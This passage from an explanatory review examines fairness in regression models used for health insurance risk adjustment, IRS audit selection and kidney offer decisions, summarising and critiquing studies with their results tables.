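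| Ordinary least squares | −$1,872 | +$293 | 12.9% |
| Penalty on squared difference | −$1,208 | +$188 | 12.8% |
| Penalty on underpayment | −$232 | +$34 | 12.5% |
| Equal averages required | −$46 | +$4 | 12.4% |

The constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and reduced R² by only half a percentage point. Group membership was not a feature, so the regression had to raise payments for conditions common in the group, and the coefficient for schizophrenia rose by 180%.

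The penalty on underpayment needs careful tuning. It is not squared, so it keeps rewarding higher predictions after the gap has closed. With the penalty at three times the strength in the table, predicted payments for the group were too high and R² fell to 9%.

The constraint did much worse in simulations where the regression had the wrong form. In one with samples of 1,000 people, R² fell from 10% to −9%, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average for everyone.

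Checking one condition at a time can also miss underpaid groups. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021) found larger underpayments for some combinations of chronic conditions in the formula for individual insurance markets. It found no consistently underpaid combination in the formula for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

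Medicare poses a harder problem because low spending can itself be a sign of disadvantage. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) studied 4.4 million beneficiaries and found that a regression like the current formula overpaid by 691 dollars for Black beneficiaries and by 1,088 dollars for Hispanic beneficiaries. These groups probably cost less because they have less access to care. Setting net compensation to zero would take money away from plans that enrol them.

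Reitsma and colleagues instead estimated how much each group would spend if it used care as white beneficiaries of similar age, health and county do. For Black and Hispanic beneficiaries, this added just over 500 dollars per person to the target. Constrained regression met the targets for all four minority groups while reducing R² by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding a fixed amount to the payment for each minority member worked as well, but the payer must then use race to set payments. The constrained formula uses race only in training and raises payments for conditions that are common in these groups, so other people with the same conditions benefit too.

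Neither method ensures that insurers spend the extra money on the people it is meant for. The targets may also be too low, because people with poor access to care may have undiagnosed conditions.

The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to pay fairly for people with several chronic illnesses. Other research still concentrates on overall accuracy. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a possible replacement for Medicare's current score by measures such as R² for log cost and rank correlation, neither of which would reveal an underpaid group.

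### Tax audits

When the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns for audit, a prediction error matters only if it changes who is selected. A prediction that is too high can lead to an audit of someone who owes nothing, which takes their time and money and causes stress. This can harm poorer people more, since an audit may delay a refund they need for rent. A prediction that is too low can let someone who has underpaid avoid an audit, at the public's expense.

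Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied this choice with IRS data from 2010 to 2014. Vertical equity means treating people differently where they differ in relevant ways, such as income. The top tenth of earners were the most likely to underreport their tax by more than $200, and they also underreported the most on average. Yet after 2010, the IRS audited people in the second to fourth income deciles at a higher rate than people in any decile above the fourth.

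The models were trained on about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoids the bias of using only people the IRS already suspected. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the top 0.644%, about 1.1 million people a year, received a simulated audit. A classifier ranks people by the probability that they underreported, while a regressor ranks them by the expected amount. If one person has a 90% chance of owing $1,000 and another has a 40% chance of owing $50,000, the classifier ranks the first person higher, while the regressor ranks the second person higher.

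Black and colleagues also tried four fairness constraints on the classifier, with income deciles as the groups. They enforced three of the constraints through the training game between a predictor and an adversary. The fourth, monotonicity, requires that the audit rate never fall as income rises, and they applied it directly when choosing whom to audit.

| Model | Revenue ($ billion) | Audits that found nothing substantial | Cost to the IRS ($ billion) |
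|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 |
| Random forest classifier | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| with demographic parity | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 |
| with equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 |
| with equalized odds | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 |
| with monotonicity | 3.00 | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| Random forest regressor | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was very good at finding people who had underreported. But it concentrated on low and middle incomes, where underreporting is easier to predict, and selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes. Predicting the amount underpaid more than tripled the revenue and moved most audits to high earners, close to how audits would be distributed if each person's underpayment were known exactly.

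Enforcing equalized odds shifted some audits away from low- and middle-income taxpayers but lost more than four fifths of the revenue. The training game constrained the classifier's ordinary yes-or-no predictions, but the IRS would audit only the top 0.644%, so even the model trained for demographic parity audited the income groups at different rates. The comparison is slightly uneven because the constrained models were trained on resampled data.

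The regressor's advantage comes with more audits of honest taxpayers. Almost a quarter of its audits found nothing substantial, affecting about 260,000 people a year, compared with about 40,000 for the classifier.

The result also depends on setting the budget as a number of audits. The regressor's audits would cost four times the IRS's average spending of 125 million dollars, because audits of high earners often have to be done in person by a trained examiner. If the budget is instead 125 million dollars, and audits follow each model's ranking until the money runs out, the regressor raises 2.2 billion dollars and the classifier 3.7 billion.

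On the same budget, the IRS could raise far more by ranking people by predicted return per dollar of audit cost. The regressor would then bring in $21.1 billion and the classifier $19.0 billion, but both would audit low earners almost exclusively. So switching to regression improves vertical equity only if the agency can pay for expensive audits.

Low earners are cheap to audit partly because IRS policy is to audit many of them by mail and treat a missing reply as an admission. In a study that Black and colleagues cite, up to 75% of mail audits of one tax credit for low earners ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or insufficient or the mail was undeliverable.

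Black and colleagues did not have access to the IRS's confidential models, so they cannot say how much its software contributed to the real pattern. Their simple linear classifier resembles the agency's historical approach, and the audit rate it produced rose roughly with income. This suggests that the high audit rates at low incomes came from other rules and choices.

### Organ offers

When a surgeon is deciding whether to accept a donor kidney, a tool from the United Network for Organ Sharing, a US transplant organisation, predicts how long the patient would wait for a good-quality kidney and how likely they are to die first. Errors in either direction can harm the patient. The surgeon may refuse a usable kidney if the predicted wait is too short, or accept a poor one when a better kidney would soon have arrived if the predicted wait is too long.

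In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public whether the tool was fair. They recruited 85 people online and kept the 83 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw ten cases, each with one donor and ten possible recipients. For every recipient, the page showed basic characteristics, the two predictions and the surgeon's decision. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7 for older and younger recipients, for women and men, and for Black recipients and everyone else.

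Nobody asked the participants to choose between fairness criteria. Telukunta and colleagues inferred their preferences with a choice model:

1. For each case, it calculates how far the groups are from independence (demographic parity), separation and sufficiency. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit.
2. It rescales these three gaps to lie between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights represent how much people care about each criterion.
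3. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each rating, and calculates how likely each rating is, allowing for some randomness in people's judgements.
4. An algorithm searches for the weights whose predicted ratings come closest to the real ones.

| Comparison | Weight on independence | Weight on separation | Weight on sufficiency | Rating predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
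| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 7 (completely fair) |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 7 (completely fair) |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1 (completely unfair) |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer separation and sufficiency, but the weights support this only for race. Indifference between the three criteria would give each a weight of 0.33, and the weights in the other two rows are not far from that. The paper reports no margins of error. In its simulation with participants split evenly between the three criteria, the estimated favourite changed from run to run.

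Separation and sufficiency also have an unusual meaning here, because Telukunta and colleagues replace the true outcome (the patient's actual wait or survival) with the surgeon's decision. The participants saw no true outcomes either, so they could not judge whether the predictions were equally accurate for each group. Only one or two recipients in each case received a kidney, far too few to compare predictions for transplanted patients between groups.

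The rescaling step is also doubtful. The printed formula always turns the largest of the three gaps in a case into 0, the value that stands for a fair system, and the smallest into 1, whether all the gaps are tiny or huge. If the code does the same, the weights do not measure preferences.

Even with a sound model, a survey of 83 people could support only rough conclusions. A simple percentage from a random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 11 points, and these participants were not a random sample. About 16 were Black, five were over 60 and three were Hispanic. A survey like this can test whether the questions make sense to people and suggest which disparities to study further, but it can't establish what the public wants, let alone what patients or surgeons want.

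The result for age deserves a follow-up because the divergence for independence was 4.10, compared with 0.13 for race and 0.09 for gender. Age is an input to the mortality prediction, and older patients face a higher risk of dying while they wait. Telukunta and colleagues consider the difference in predictions medically justified and recommend explaining it to the public. A better test would show people how accurate the predictions had been for older and younger patients, then ask whether the difference still seemed unfair.
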